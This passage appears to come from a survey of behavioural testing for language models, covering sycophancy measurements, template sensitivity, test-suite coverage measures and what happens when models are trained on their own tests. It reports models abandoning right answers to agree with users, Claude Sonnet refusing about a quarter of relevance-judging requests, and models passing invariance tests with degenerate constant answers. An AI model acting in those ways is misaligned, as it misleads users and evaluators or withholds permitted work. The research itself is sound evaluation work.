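Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, a late objection in which the user proposes an answer. They then measured how often the model's final answer matched the user's. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early |
|---|---|---|
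| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

SycEval found that early objections had more effect than late ones, but the reverse was true in three of the five comparisons when early and late objections were matched on whether they named an answer. In the free-answer test, naming an answer raised Llama's rate by almost 50 points at each of the two weakest objection strengths. At the two strongest, where SycEval's late objections already name an answer, naming one had almost no effect. This pattern is good evidence that naming an answer caused the difference SycEval found.

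The models are small and open, whereas SycEval tested proprietary ones, so these results don't show how much of the original 5-point gap came from naming. Part of the naming effect also isn't sycophancy. On multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-4B had first answered wrongly, naming the right answer raised the model's share of right final answers from 13.8% to 42.4%. On questions it had first answered correctly, naming a wrong answer had almost no effect (2.0% without it and 1.0% with it). Users would welcome the first change, so Gupta and colleagues advise benchmark authors to report changes toward right and wrong answers separately.

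The position of the answer-format instruction was another confound. When Gupta and colleagues moved it from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave up its right answer 19.0 points more often on the same 36 multiple-choice questions, while Qwen3-4B did so 7.8 points less often. The wording also changed slightly in that move, but the effect still differed between models in a free-answer test that kept the wording the same. There, the move lowered Llama's rate by 5.1 points and left Qwen3-4B's practically unchanged. A tester who used only one position could therefore rank two models by how they react to the instruction.

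### Why a rewording changes the result

Sometimes the system can't handle a certain wording. XLM-RoBERTa's 25% on sentences with "before" is probably an example, since people do describe the order of events that way. Each template's pass rate is then correct for its wording, and only the average is arbitrary, because it depends on how many templates of each kind the tester wrote. The variation between wordings is also a finding, and a tester can check for it with an invariance test that treats several wordings of one statement as a single case.

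In other cases the rewording changes the task. MacPhail and colleagues have templates with two times, such as "I was enduring Insomnia for 6 weeks, 8 weeks ago I started taking cymbalta." The model has to compare six with eight to work out that the insomnia began after the drug, so a failure might come from poor arithmetic rather than a poor grasp of "before" and "after". Reversing a rating scale has a similar effect. When Wongso and colleagues asked Jev to rate infant mortality with 0.0 as the highest level, it spread its probability almost evenly over the ratings instead of reversing them to match the scale. Averaging results from such a template with the others mixes two skills in one score, so test designers should give the template its own functionality or remove it from the suite.

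The worst mistakes of this kind reverse the right answer. An earlier version of JudgeSense had a template in which "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings, which made every judge look less consistent than it was. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version. They now check automatically that the two wordings in a pair allow the same answers and aren't opposite questions, but they acknowledge that this can't prove the wordings require the same judgment. A tester can get better evidence by having people answer the filled-in sentences without seeing the expected labels. If people's answers also change with the wording, the problem is in the template.

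The third cause is the scoring method. Software that looks for "YES" may count a correct answer as a failure if the model writes a sentence instead, and some wordings lead to more such sentences than others. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Hua and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid answer matching and from scoring based on the model's probabilities. They found that results vary less between templates when another language model does the grading. But the grader is also sensitive to wording, and JudgeSense measures that sensitivity.

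Missing answers can be common enough to dominate a result. In the JudgeSense test of relevance, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of requests, and 22.4% of its replies were unusable. A system that refuses 61% of the cases from one template and passes 90% of those it answers would have a pass rate of 90% if the tester leaves out refusals, 35% if they count as failures, and 96% if they count as passes. Reporting refusals and unreadable answers separately, as JudgeSense does, lets readers see whether the system's judgments changed or only how often it answered.

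### More templates, the spread or the worst template

Seshadri and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of templates, or test sentences that people write individually. More templates reduce the influence of any one wording, for the same reason that they shrink a clustered standard error. If the pass rates of similar templates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 10 points with four templates and 4 points with 25.

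Language models can now write the variations. *BiasTestGPT* (Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), an early tool for this, used ChatGPT to produce 7,236 sentences for testing social bias. They were longer than template sentences but tended to be more positive in tone. A suite written by one model may therefore reflect that model's style instead of a human author's. Extra templates also don't help if the answers to all of them are scored with the same faulty matching, or if many of the templates change the task.

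Reporting the spread of results across wordings helps readers more than adding tests and reporting only an average. In the fill-in-the-blank task, the four rewordings averaged 55.3% with a standard deviation of 36.8 points, so readers who saw both numbers wouldn't trust the average. But the spread depends on how much the tester changed the templates' wording, and it includes random variation, which is large when each template has few cases. It also doesn't show why the results differ. When comparing two systems, the number of templates on which each one does better is often more useful.

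The pass rate on the worst template matters most when people can choose their wording to defeat the system. People who want to get past a hate-speech filter will try different phrasings until one works, so a filter that catches 95% of threats on average but only 10% with one phrasing offers little protection against them. Customers have no reason to look for weak spots in a tool that sorts their reviews, so judging it by its worst template would be too harsh unless many of them write that way.

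The pass rate of the worst template also tends to fall as a suite gains templates, even if the system handles every wording equally well. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of passing any case, independently of the others, and each template has 20 cases. With ten templates, the worst one has about a 76% chance of a pass rate of 80% or less. With 50 templates, the worst one has about an 89% chance of a pass rate of 75% or less. The standard for an acceptable worst-template pass rate should therefore depend on the number of templates in the suite.

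The worst template is also the most likely to contain a mistake, such as the wrong label that Luz de Araujo and Roth found in the suite for duplicate questions. Before publishing a worst-template figure, the tester should read the failed cases, check how the software scored them, and run the template again with new words in the slots. If the pass rate rises, the low result was probably due to chance or a problem with the original words.

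## Whether the coverage of a suite can be measured

Rewording a template tests the same behavior again, but behaviors that no template covers remain untested. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe the functionalities in a suite as a subset of P, the set of all functionalities that matter for the task. P is hypothetical because nobody has listed its members. Their example is the CheckList sentiment suite, which tests whether the label for "I do not like Mary's favourite movie" stays the same when "Mary" becomes "Maria". Changing the name of an organization should not affect the sentiment either, but the suite has no test for that.

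A high pass rate gives no information about how much of P a suite covers, because the formula uses only cases that somebody wrote. Suppose a system averages 95% over 40 functionalities. If P has 50 members, the suite covers 80% of them, and the system's average over all of P is between 76% and 96%, depending on how it does on the ten untested functionalities. If P has 400 members, the suite covers 10%, and the average is between 9.5% and 99.5%.

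P may not even have a definite size. A tester could treat changed names as one functionality, or as three (people, places and organizations), or as dozens if names from different countries count separately. To state coverage as a percentage, the tester first has to choose something countable to stand in for P. Researchers have proposed several candidates:

| What the tester counts | What the tester needs |
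|---|---|
| Cells in a list of capabilities | An agreed list |
| Activity inside the model | Access to the model's internal values |
| Stated requirements | A written specification and an open model to judge the tests |
| Tools, paths and other features of an agent | Records of the agent's runs |
| Kinds of failure already seen | A collection of failures |

### Filled cells in a capability list

The simplest measure uses CheckList's grid, which crosses ten capabilities with three types of test to make 30 cells. Coverage is the share of cells relevant to the task that contain at least one test. Empty cells show testers where they could add tests. In the CheckList user study, people given the list of capabilities tested more than twice as many of them as people without it.

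A filled cell is less informative than an empty one. The CheckList sentiment suite has invariance tests for changed personal names and locations, so its cell for named entities is filled, even though the suite has no such test for organizations' names. A count of filled cells doesn't show that gap.

The percentage also depends on whose list the tester uses. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) surveyed benchmarks for language understanding, focusing on diagnostic datasets, which sort their examples by linguistic phenomenon. Each example is usually a pair of sentences, and the system must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They found no standard set of phenomena that such a dataset should cover, and no agreed names for the categories.

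FraCaS, a collection from 1996, has 346 problems under nine headings: quantifiers, plurals, anaphora (words like "she" that refer back to something), ellipsis (words left out because the reader can supply them), adjectives, comparatives, time, verbs and attitudes. GLUE, an English benchmark from 2018, sorts 1,104 pairs under four: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge and common sense. Ellipsis is a main heading in FraCaS but a subdivision of sentence structure in GLUE.

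Suppose a tester writes four tests, one each for named entities, prepositional phrases, the logic of "and" and "or", and world knowledge. The tests fill all four of GLUE's main categories but match none of the headings in FraCaS, so coverage is 100% by GLUE's list and zero by FraCaS's.

The share of examples in a category can also vary, both between datasets and within one. GLUE labels 26% of its pairs as knowledge and common sense, while ALUE, a similar benchmark for Arabic, labels 16%. FraCaS has 80 problems on quantifiers and eight on verbs. Counting filled cells would make all of these categories look equally covered.

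AL Jallad and colleagues suggest that linguists help build a global hierarchy of phenomena, and they ask why the field has no equivalent of an industrial ISO standard. A shared hierarchy would make coverage figures comparable, but it would still contain only what the experts had thought of. Microsoft's sentiment team, for example, came up with tests that CheckList's inventors had not considered.

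### What code coverage can and can't show

Software engineers can measure coverage by counting which parts of the program run during the tests, without having to list behaviors. The most common version, statement coverage, is the share of the program's lines that at least one test runs. Tests can't have checked a line they never ran, so a low figure reliably indicates a gap.

A high figure is much weaker evidence, because running a line doesn't check it. A test that calls a function and ignores the result covers every line the function runs, but it passes even if the answer is wrong. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught. Among suites with the same number of tests, they found only a low to moderate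 correlation between coverage and the number of faults caught. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but a poor measure of how good the tests are.

Behavioral suites have the same weakness. For example, the mislabeled questions about Rachel and Christian covered the order of names, but a system could fail them only by answering correctly.

Statement coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. A sentiment classifier runs much the same code for every sentence, so a single test case would cover almost all of it. Researchers therefore look at the values the network computes instead of which lines of code run.

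### Activity inside the model

A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, that each output a number. The simplest internal measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output rises above a threshold for at least one test case. A finer version divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into equal bins and counts the bins that the tests reach.

Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, adapted the version with bins to BERT and RoBERTa. They track two kinds of values. Word values represent each word at each layer of the network, and attention values determine how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. Coverage is then

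coverage = (word bins reached + λ × attention bins reached) / (all word bins + λ × all attention bins)

where λ sets the weight of the attention values.

BERT has millions of these values, and many have little to do with the task. Sekhon and colleagues therefore train a small extra layer to find the words and pairs of words that matter most to the model's predictions. This gives them a mask that removes the rest from the count of bins reached. Their formula applies the mask only to the numerator, so a suite that reached every bin for the important words would still score below 100% if the mask left anything out.

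They used the measure to shorten CheckList suites by going through the cases and dropping any that didn't raise coverage. In their example, they keep "I liked the cabin crew." and drop "We like this food." and "I liked this aircraft." because these produce the same attention activity as the first. Across 23 sentiment tests, this removed about 64% of the cases for BERT and 63% for RoBERTa. The version without the mask removed nearly the same number.

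Sekhon and colleagues also report that failure rates on the remaining cases were 13.78 percentage points higher for BERT and 7.29 points higher for RoBERTa. They got these increases by trying ten settings of the filter for each test and keeping the highest failure rate. On the test that changes names, BERT's failure rate was 5.14% before filtering, 100% at the chosen setting and 16.86% on average over the ten. Averaged over all settings and tests, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa. Deleting cases at random would leave the failure rate unchanged on average, so these results give little reason to think the filter is better than random deletion at keeping the cases that fail. A smaller suite saves developers time, but choosing its cases by coverage may be little better than choosing them at random.

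Another experiment measured the coverage of three test sets from Dynabench, a project in which people write examples in rounds of increasing difficulty. The first set covered 17.5% of the bins in a larger RoBERTa model, the first two together covered 18.2%, and all three covered 18.5%. The rise suggests that the later rounds added something new. Nobody knows how many of the remaining bins correspond to behavior that a user would see, so the other 81.5% can't be read as the share of important behavior left untested.

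### Neuron coverage in later studies

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader test of internal measures. It compares seven of them, though not mask neuron coverage, on language models from BERT to Llama-2, all of which are now old. It tests whether the measures respond to errors, variety and the balance of labels, and whether they help testers generate inputs that cause errors.

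To study errors, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" was harmless, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped the answer. Adding either set of copies to the originals raised coverage on most measures, but the copies that caused errors raised it by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones. One measure counts neurons that go outside their normal range. For the models built like Llama-2, it rose by 21.6 points with the harmless copies and 22.1 points with the copies that caused errors. Many of these differences were statistically significant, but they are too small for a tester to treat a rise in coverage as a sign that a suite has found faults.

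The measures responded better to variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with a suite of equal size made by slightly altering a small subset of them, and with a larger suite made in the same way. A useful measure should rank the originals first, the larger altered suite second and the smaller one last. The measures ranked the suites in that order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, while random guessing would do so about one time in six.

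Simple neuron coverage failed this test when its threshold was too easy to reach. These are its values for BERT, in percent:

| Suite | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 different texts | 100.0 | 99.9 | 83.0 |
| Altered copies of a subset, larger suite | 100.0 | 99.9 | 74.6 |
| Altered copies of a subset, equal size | 100.0 | 99.9 | 65.7 |

At the two lower thresholds, all three suites have practically full coverage, so the measure can't distinguish 5,000 different texts from thousands of near-copies. The altered suites resemble a behavioral suite built from a few templates and long word lists. Neuron coverage would be 100% for such a suite and for a far more varied one. Adding thousands of inputs that BERT got wrong didn't change these figures.

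The tests of label balance compared 2,500 texts with one label, 5,000 texts with that label and 5,000 texts split between two labels. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 comparisons. This is the best result in the study, but it has little practical value for a suite whose cases have labels, since the tester can count the labels.

To generate new inputs, Ren and colleagues made random changes to existing texts, such as replacing words with synonyms, and kept any new text that raised coverage as a starting point for further changes. Without guidance from coverage, 1,589 of 10,000 generated texts caused an error. Simple neuron coverage raised that number to 1,604, each of the other two measures they tried raised it to about 1,800, and all three together raised it to 2,045. The combination found 29% more errors than random changes alone and took about four and a half minutes longer to compute.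 Their explanation is that each rise in coverage is a weak signal, but the signals add up when the search repeatedly builds on them.

Internal measures can show that a suite is repetitive, and they can help a search find more faults. Both uses require access to the model's internal values, which rules out many commercial systems. Measured coverage also depends on the model, so the same suite can have different coverage on BERT and Llama-2.

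### Stated requirements

A written specification gives the tester a list of requirements that doesn't depend on the model's internals. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a coverage measure based on such a list for programs that language models write from a prompt. Prompt coverage is the share of the prompt's requirements that at least one test checks, as judged by another language model.

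One of their examples is a prompt for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m. Its three requirements are that the function compute the average, round it and convert it to binary, and return −1 if n is greater than m. Two tests use ordinary inputs, such as 1 and 5, and a third uses 7 and 5. Without the third test, no test would cover the last requirement.

To decide whether a test covers a requirement, the method asks an open language model whether the test is consistent with the prompt, and measures the model's surprise at the answer "yes", which is high when the model considers that answer unlikely. It then repeats the question while artificially increasing the model's attention to one requirement. The test covers requirement i if

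surprise with requirement i emphasized − ordinary surprise < τ

where τ is a threshold at or just below zero. If the test and the requirement belong together, the extra attention should make "yes" more likely. Tambon and colleagues chose τ by trying values on a small set of examples, because changing a model's attention also causes random shifts.

The method can reveal faults that statement coverage misses. Suppose the generated function lacks the check for n greater than m. The two ordinary tests run every line, so statement coverage is 100%. The third test exposes the fault but runs no new lines, so by that measure it looks redundant.

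To see whether the measure helps in practice, Tambon and colleagues collected faulty programs from two sets of coding problems, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, and had a language model write more tests. They gave the model either the faulty program with the untested lines marked or the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and a correct one behave differently on it, and detects the fault if the faulty program fails the test and the correct one passes.

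| | Guided by code coverage | Guided by prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+: faults triggered, of 88 | 54 | 81 |
| HumanEval+: faults detected, of 88 | 16 | 43 |
| LiveCodeBench: faults triggered, of 68 | 35 | 52 |
| LiveCodeBench: faults detected, of 68 | 16 | 39 |

The model found 49% and 57% of the faults when guided by prompt coverage, compared with 18% and 24% when guided by code coverage. But it saw the requirements in one condition and a faulty program in the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coverage measure. A model that has just read faulty code may copy the code's mistakes into the expected answers. A third condition, with the prompt but no marks, would show how much the marks contribute.

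The gap between triggering and detecting faults is also an example of running code without checking it. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code coverage and those guided by prompt coverage each triggered 38 faults that they failed to detect. The prompt coverage result shows that knowing which requirement to test doesn't guarantee that the test expects the right answer.

In a separate analysis, Tambon and colleagues found that suites with higher prompt coverage were more likely to detect faults, even after controlling for the number of tests. The size of the effect depended on which model measured the coverage. With three tests per suite on HumanEval+, going from zero to full prompt coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points when Qwen2.5-Coder measured the coverage and by 15 when Gemma3 did. On LiveCodeBench, the increases were 7 and 9 points, respectively.

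These results are for short Python programs. A similar measure could work for language systems with written rules, such as a platform's definition of hate speech or a customer-service chatbot's instructions, but the experiments didn't test this. Requirements can also be too broad. If a specification says that names must not affect the sentiment label, the test that swaps "Mary" for "Maria" may count as covering it even if no test checks organizations' names. Anything the specification leaves out, such as fairness between groups, doesn't count toward coverage.

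### A combined index for agents

An agent that uses software tools gives testers more to count than a classifier does. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposed five kinds of coverage in March 2026. They measure how many of the agent's tools the tests call, how many different sequences of actions occur, how many internal states the agent reaches, how many extreme input values its tools receive, and how many of the intended language models the tester has tried. Each is a number from 0 to 1, and the overall index is their geometric mean:

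coverage = (C₁ × C₂ × C₃ × C₄ × C₅)^(1/5)

If any of the five components is zero, the whole index is zero. A suite that gets full marks on four of them but has not been run on any of the intended models would score 0.80 with an ordinary average but 0 on this index. Bhardwaj chose the formula so that a high score on one component can't make up for a zero on another.

The penalty shrinks quickly, though. If the developer intends the agent to work with five models and the tester tries one, that part rises from 0 to 0.2 and the index jumps from 0 to 0.72. An agent with 100 tools would score 0.40 after tests that called only one of them, if everything else were complete. The index therefore flags an empty category much better than a nearly empty one, and the five separate numbers are more useful than their mean for deciding what to test next.

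The five parts also differ in how certain their totals are. The developer knows how many tools the agent has, so a tool coverage of 0.3 means that 70% of the tools are untested. A value of 1 means only that the tests called every tool at least once, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, and even a trivial call counts.

Nobody knows how many sequences of actions are possible, so that total has to be an estimate. One option is a formula called Chao1, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area when some have escaped notice:

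estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different sequences seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If many sequences have occurred only once, many others probably haven't appeared yet. If tests produce 40 different sequences, with 12 seen once and six seen twice, the estimated total is 52 and coverage is 77%. If the next test produces a new sequence, the estimated total rises to about 55 and coverage drops to 74%, even though the suite has covered more. This is reasonable for an estimate, but it would confuse anyone who expected coverage to rise with every test.

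Chao1 is also limited to what the tests could plausibly produce. If no test asks an airline's agent for a refund, the record contains no evidence of the sequences that refunds would involve.

The measure for internal states depends even more on a guess. It is 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of different states reached and λ is the number the tester expects. A suite that reaches 50 states has 63% coverage if the tester expected 50 and 86% if the tester expected 25.

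### Groups of observed failures

Testers can also work backward from failures by collecting wrong answers, grouping them by apparent cause, and checking whether the suite has a test for each group. Microsoft's sentiment team did something similar after each round of bug fixes. These groups have an advantage over a linguist's list because every group comes from at least one real mistake.

The groups show where the system has failed, so they can't confirm that it handles anything well. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Customers may report an insulting reply from a chatbot but not a fluent answer with a wrong date. A group called "names" could hide the difference between people and organizations as easily as a cell in CheckList's grid does.

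If the failures come from a random sample of real use, the Chao1 formula can roughly estimate how many kinds of failure are missing. Suppose a sample contains ten kinds, five of them seen once and two seen twice. The estimated total is 10 + 25/4, or about 16, so the tester should expect at least six more kinds. The estimate depends on how broadly the failures are grouped, so it is useful as a warning that the list is incomplete but not as a precise count.

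### Finding gaps and ruling them out

A coverage measure could show that a suite has no gaps only if the list it measures against included everything that matters and the tests for each entry caught any fault in that entry. These two conditions closely resemble Goodenough and Gerhart's conditions for a test that proves a program correct, and they are just as hard to meet.

The first condition can hold when the list is closed. A developer can name all of an agent's tools or all the models it supports, and HateCheck could include each of its seven chosen groups equally often. A tester can then truthfully claim that every item has a test. The second condition fails even then, because one successful call to a tool is little evidence that other calls will succeed. For language as a whole, neither condition holds, so none of the measures can show that nothing is missing.

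Finding a gap in a suite is much easier than measuring its coverage, because a single missing test is enough. A tester who finds an empty cell, an unmarked requirement or a tool that no test calls knows what to write next. Low neuron coverage is harder to act on, because the tester can't work out from a list of inactive neurons which sentence to write. The first three are therefore more useful for planning a suite, while internal measures such as neuron coverage are better for trimming repetitive cases or guiding an automatic search.

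A coverage percentage is most informative when the tester publishes the list behind it. A reader who knows that a suite tests nine of CheckList's ten capabilities can object that the list has no entry for sarcasm, which "90% coverage" alone would not reveal.

Testers can also estimate how many functionalities a list leaves out by having two people each write a list independently. If each person lists 20 functionalities and ten appear on both lists, the second person found half of what the first one found. If the second person also found half of all the functionalities, the total is about 40. The two lists together contain 30, so about ten are missing. This works only if the two people don't think alike. Colleagues with the same training will tend to list the same functionalities and overlook the same ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

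## Whether a score makes the tests a target

The gaps in a suite do more harm once developers start working to raise its pass rate. If a suite covers 40 of the 400 behaviors that matter, its pass rate may still be a fair guide to the other 360, as long as nobody has given the 40 special attention. Developers who know what the suite contains can improve those 40 without improving the rest.

Critics of aggregate scores argue that publishing a total makes the tests likely to become a target. Readers can easily rank systems by a total, which is hard to do with a table of 29 pass rates. Developers then gain customers or publications by ranking higher, and the easiest way to do that is to work on the tested cases. The pass rate rises, but the system has not acquired the capability being tested. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds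 that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

Supporters of scores can accept the first two steps and dispute the last. A model that trains on negation tests might learn something about negation, just as a student who practices on old exam papers usually learns some of the subject. Researchers can check by experiment whether it does.

Tests can also become targets without a ranking. If a developer finds that a model misreads three reclaimed slurs, adds training examples for those three and runs HateCheck again, the pass rate will rise. This is a sensible use of a diagnostic suite, but the new pass rate is weaker evidence than the old one of how the model handles other slurs.

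### A diagnostic set outside the ranking

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, tried to keep their benchmark's diagnostic set from becoming a target. The benchmark ranks systems by a plain average over nine English tasks, and the website reports diagnostic results separately, so a system can't move up the ranking by doing well on them. They offer the set "not as a benchmark" but as a tool for analyzing errors, comparing models and writing harder examples.

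Their reason is that they picked the examples by hand to illustrate certain phenomena. The task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, also has no natural distribution of inputs to sample from. They therefore don't expect results on the set to predict how a system will do in an application.

They also advise readers to compare different models on the same category, rather than one model's scores across categories. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, one early model scored 85 on sentences with words like "all" and 42 on double negation. Wang and colleagues found that the word "all" alone was often enough of a clue, so the 85 partly reflects a shortcut.

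Ranking the models by diagnostic score instead of task average would have put a different model first. The model with the highest task average, 70.0, scored 22 on the diagnostic set. A version trained on each task separately averaged 66.5 on the tasks but scored 28 on the diagnostic set. Six researchers who labeled a sample of the diagnostic pairs averaged 80. Every diagnostic example uses the same task format, and the second model was also slightly better at the ordinary task with that format, so its higher diagnostic score is not evidence of broader understanding.

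SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE from 2019, also has a separate test for gender bias, called Winogender. Researchers have to run it before they can see their results on the other test sets. The leaderboard shows the Winogender result, but according to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021), a large majority of papers that report SuperGLUE test results leave it out.

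### What hard test sets leave out

By 2021, the best systems were near or above human performance on all nine GLUE tasks, yet testers could easily find simple cases that the systems failed. Some researchers wanted to replace ordinary benchmarks with test sets that are hard by design. Bowman and Dahl agree that the benchmarks were broken, but argue that this remedy "only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure".

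Their main objection is to adversarial filtering, in which researchers collect many candidate examples and keep those that a reference model gets wrong. If the reference model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new test consists of the 100 it missed, it scores 0% on the new test. A second model that is also right 90% of the time, but makes unrelated mistakes, would score about 90% and rank far above the reference model, even though the two are equally accurate on the original questions.

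Filtering also removes test items for skills that the reference model has already mastered. If a later model loses one of those skills, the test won't detect it.

This objection doesn't apply to most behavioral suites, because their writers choose the cases in advance and don't filter them by one model's mistakes. But a related objection does. Experts who write the examples control the data used to judge their own field's systems, and they tend to choose phenomena the field already studies. Bowman and Dahl think this is helpful for diagnosing particular failures but counterproductive in a benchmark meant to set priorities. A total calculated from CheckList's capabilities would encourage work on negation and typos because those are on the list.

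They propose better ordinary benchmarks instead, with more varied data, more reliable labels, enough examples to detect small differences, and separate tests for social bias. Their position paper has no experiments and doesn't explain how a better ordinary benchmark would avoid becoming a target. GLUE became one within three years, even though its ranking left out the diagnostic set.

### Training a model on its own tests

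The most direct evidence on whether the capability improves with the pass rate comes from the BELUGA experiments, in which Luz de Araujo and Roth deliberately trained models on behavioral suites. They split each suite so that no test case was also a training case. In the simplest setup, they trained BERT on ordinary data and then on the suite.

They then repeated the training, each time leaving out one part of the suite and testing the model on that part. The part left out was a single functionality, a whole capability or one of the three test types. The table gives their combined score, G, for the sentiment model. The pass rates are calculated from G, assuming the same held-out accuracy for every row after training.

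| Sentiment model | G | Average pass rate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the suite | 72.94 | 60% |
| After: new cases of functionalities it trained on | 90.31 | 100% |
| After: held-out functionalities | 86.58 | 91% |
| After: held-out capabilities | 80.95 | 80% |
| After: held-out test types | 65.98 | 55% |

The suite's pass rate rose by about 40 points. The gain was about half as large on capabilities the model had not trained on, and the pass rate fell on test types it had not trained on. Accuracy on film reviews also dropped, from 91.7% to 82.3%. A developer who published only the second row would greatly overstate the improvement, even though the test cases in that row were new to the model.

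The reading-comprehension model that passed about 90% of its suite went from answering 84.58% of ordinary questions exactly right to 3.82%. Five of the eight training methods that Luz de Araujo and Roth tried in this setup caused a drop of this kind. With the other three, the model still got more than 83% of the ordinary questions right.

### How a constant answer passes

Luz de Araujo and Roth traced these collapses to degenerate solutions. A constant answer passes every invariance test because it never changes.

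Training can push a model toward such an answer. For each pair of original and altered texts, Luz de Araujo and Roth minimized

loss = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model assigns to each label for the original text, and q₁, q₂ and so on are those for the altered one. Suppose that a sensible model gives a positive tweet a 90% probability of being positive, both before and after a change of city name. It is perfectly consistent, but its loss is still about 0.33. A model that calls every tweet negative with complete certainty has a loss of zero. The formula rewards certainty as well as consistency, and doesn't check whether the label is right.

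The sentiment model did this when the researchers left out the labeled minimum functionality tests. It called 95.18% of the film reviews negative, although only 47.25% of them were, but just 0.29% of the minimum functionality cases, where the correct share was 43.42%. It had in effect learned one answer for each kind of text. Such a model still passes invariance tests, because changing a name in a tweet doesn't change what kind of text it is, so the answer stays the same.

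The reading model was also trained on labeled tests, and it passed those almost perfectly. On the invariance tests and the ordinary questions, some versions answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. This is probably because the labeled tests came from templates, while the invariance tests were altered versions of the Wikipedia passages and questions in the ordinary data. A model that can tell templates from Wikipedia can answer the template questions correctly and give a constant answer to the Wikipedia ones, which passes the invariance tests but fails nearly every ordinary question.

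Labeling tests with the right answer prevents this. The directional tests in the duplicate-question suite have these labels, so a model that always gives the same answer fails many of them. The model trained on that suite without minimum functionality tests classified 58.70% of ordinary question pairs as "not duplicates", close to the true share of 63.25%.

### Gains on untrained functionalities

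The same experiments also provide good evidence that training on behavioral tests can improve performance beyond the functionalities trained on. In sentiment analysis, 22 of the 24 combinations of training setup and method significantly improved G on functionalities held out of training. The best raised it by 18.44 points, to 91.39, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 93% on those functionalities. Accuracy on film reviews fell by less than two points. For held-out capabilities, the largest gain was 12.84 points.

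That best result came from training first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases, using a method called Fish, which favors model changes that help on several functionalities at once. Mixing in ordinary data largely prevented the collapses. Averaged over the three tasks and all eight methods, the score on ordinary data was 67.52 when training ended with the suite alone and 87.98 when it ended with the mixture. The original models scored about 89.

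Some of the gain in sentiment analysis may have little to do with the capabilities being tested. Training on any part of the suite would teach the model the "neutral" label and the language of airline customers, which are missing from the film reviews it was trained on. Both would help on the parts left out. That is useful to a developer who needs them, but it doesn't show that the model learned about negation from tests of other capabilities.

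The other two tasks fit this explanation. In the duplicate-question task, the largest gains were 6.91 points on held-out functionalities and 2.19 on held-out capabilities. In reading comprehension, they were 4.70 and 0.51, and the 0.51-point gain was not significant.

One of the reading models clearly shows how a pass rate can rise without the capability. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained it in the standard way on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases. It answered 85.45% of the ordinary questions exactly right, slightly more than the original model, so it hadn't learned a degenerate solution that would have revealed the problem. Judging by its scores, it passed about 98% of the suite, up from 56%, but only about 54% of the cases when their functionality was missing from training, so training on the other tests hadn't improved its performance on those functionalities.

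These experiments show that a pass rate can improve far faster than the behavior it is supposed to represent. They don't show how often developers cause this, because the researchers trained on the tests deliberately and weren't competing for a ranking. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioral tests with current methods.

### Training on HateCheck

Luz de Araujo and Roth got similar results in their earlier HateCheck study, in which they trained BERT on tweets and then on part of the suite. Accuracy improved significantly on held-out functionalities and even more on held-out protected groups. It fell slightly on held-out capabilities, but the change was small enough to be chance. Apparently, training on one negation test helped the models with another, but training on tests of threats or slurs did not help them with negation.

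The larger gain for groups probably comes from the templates. HateCheck puts the names of all seven groups into the same sentences, so a model trained on "I hate immigrants" has already seen all of "I hate women" except the last word.

The models also became worse at classifying ordinary tweets. One harmless tweet asks for a scholarship in letters separated by spaces. A model put the probability that this tweet was not hateful at 98.46% before training on HateCheck and 1.39% afterward. Luz de Araujo and Roth suspect that the spacing was responsible, because every HateCheck case with added spaces is hateful. A model can pass those cases by treating the spaces as a sign of hate, but it will then also flag harmless text written that way.

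A model can also fit a test suite too closely without training on any of its cases. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write texts to fool a hate-speech model and retrained the model on those texts, over four rounds. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last, compared with 77% for Perspective.

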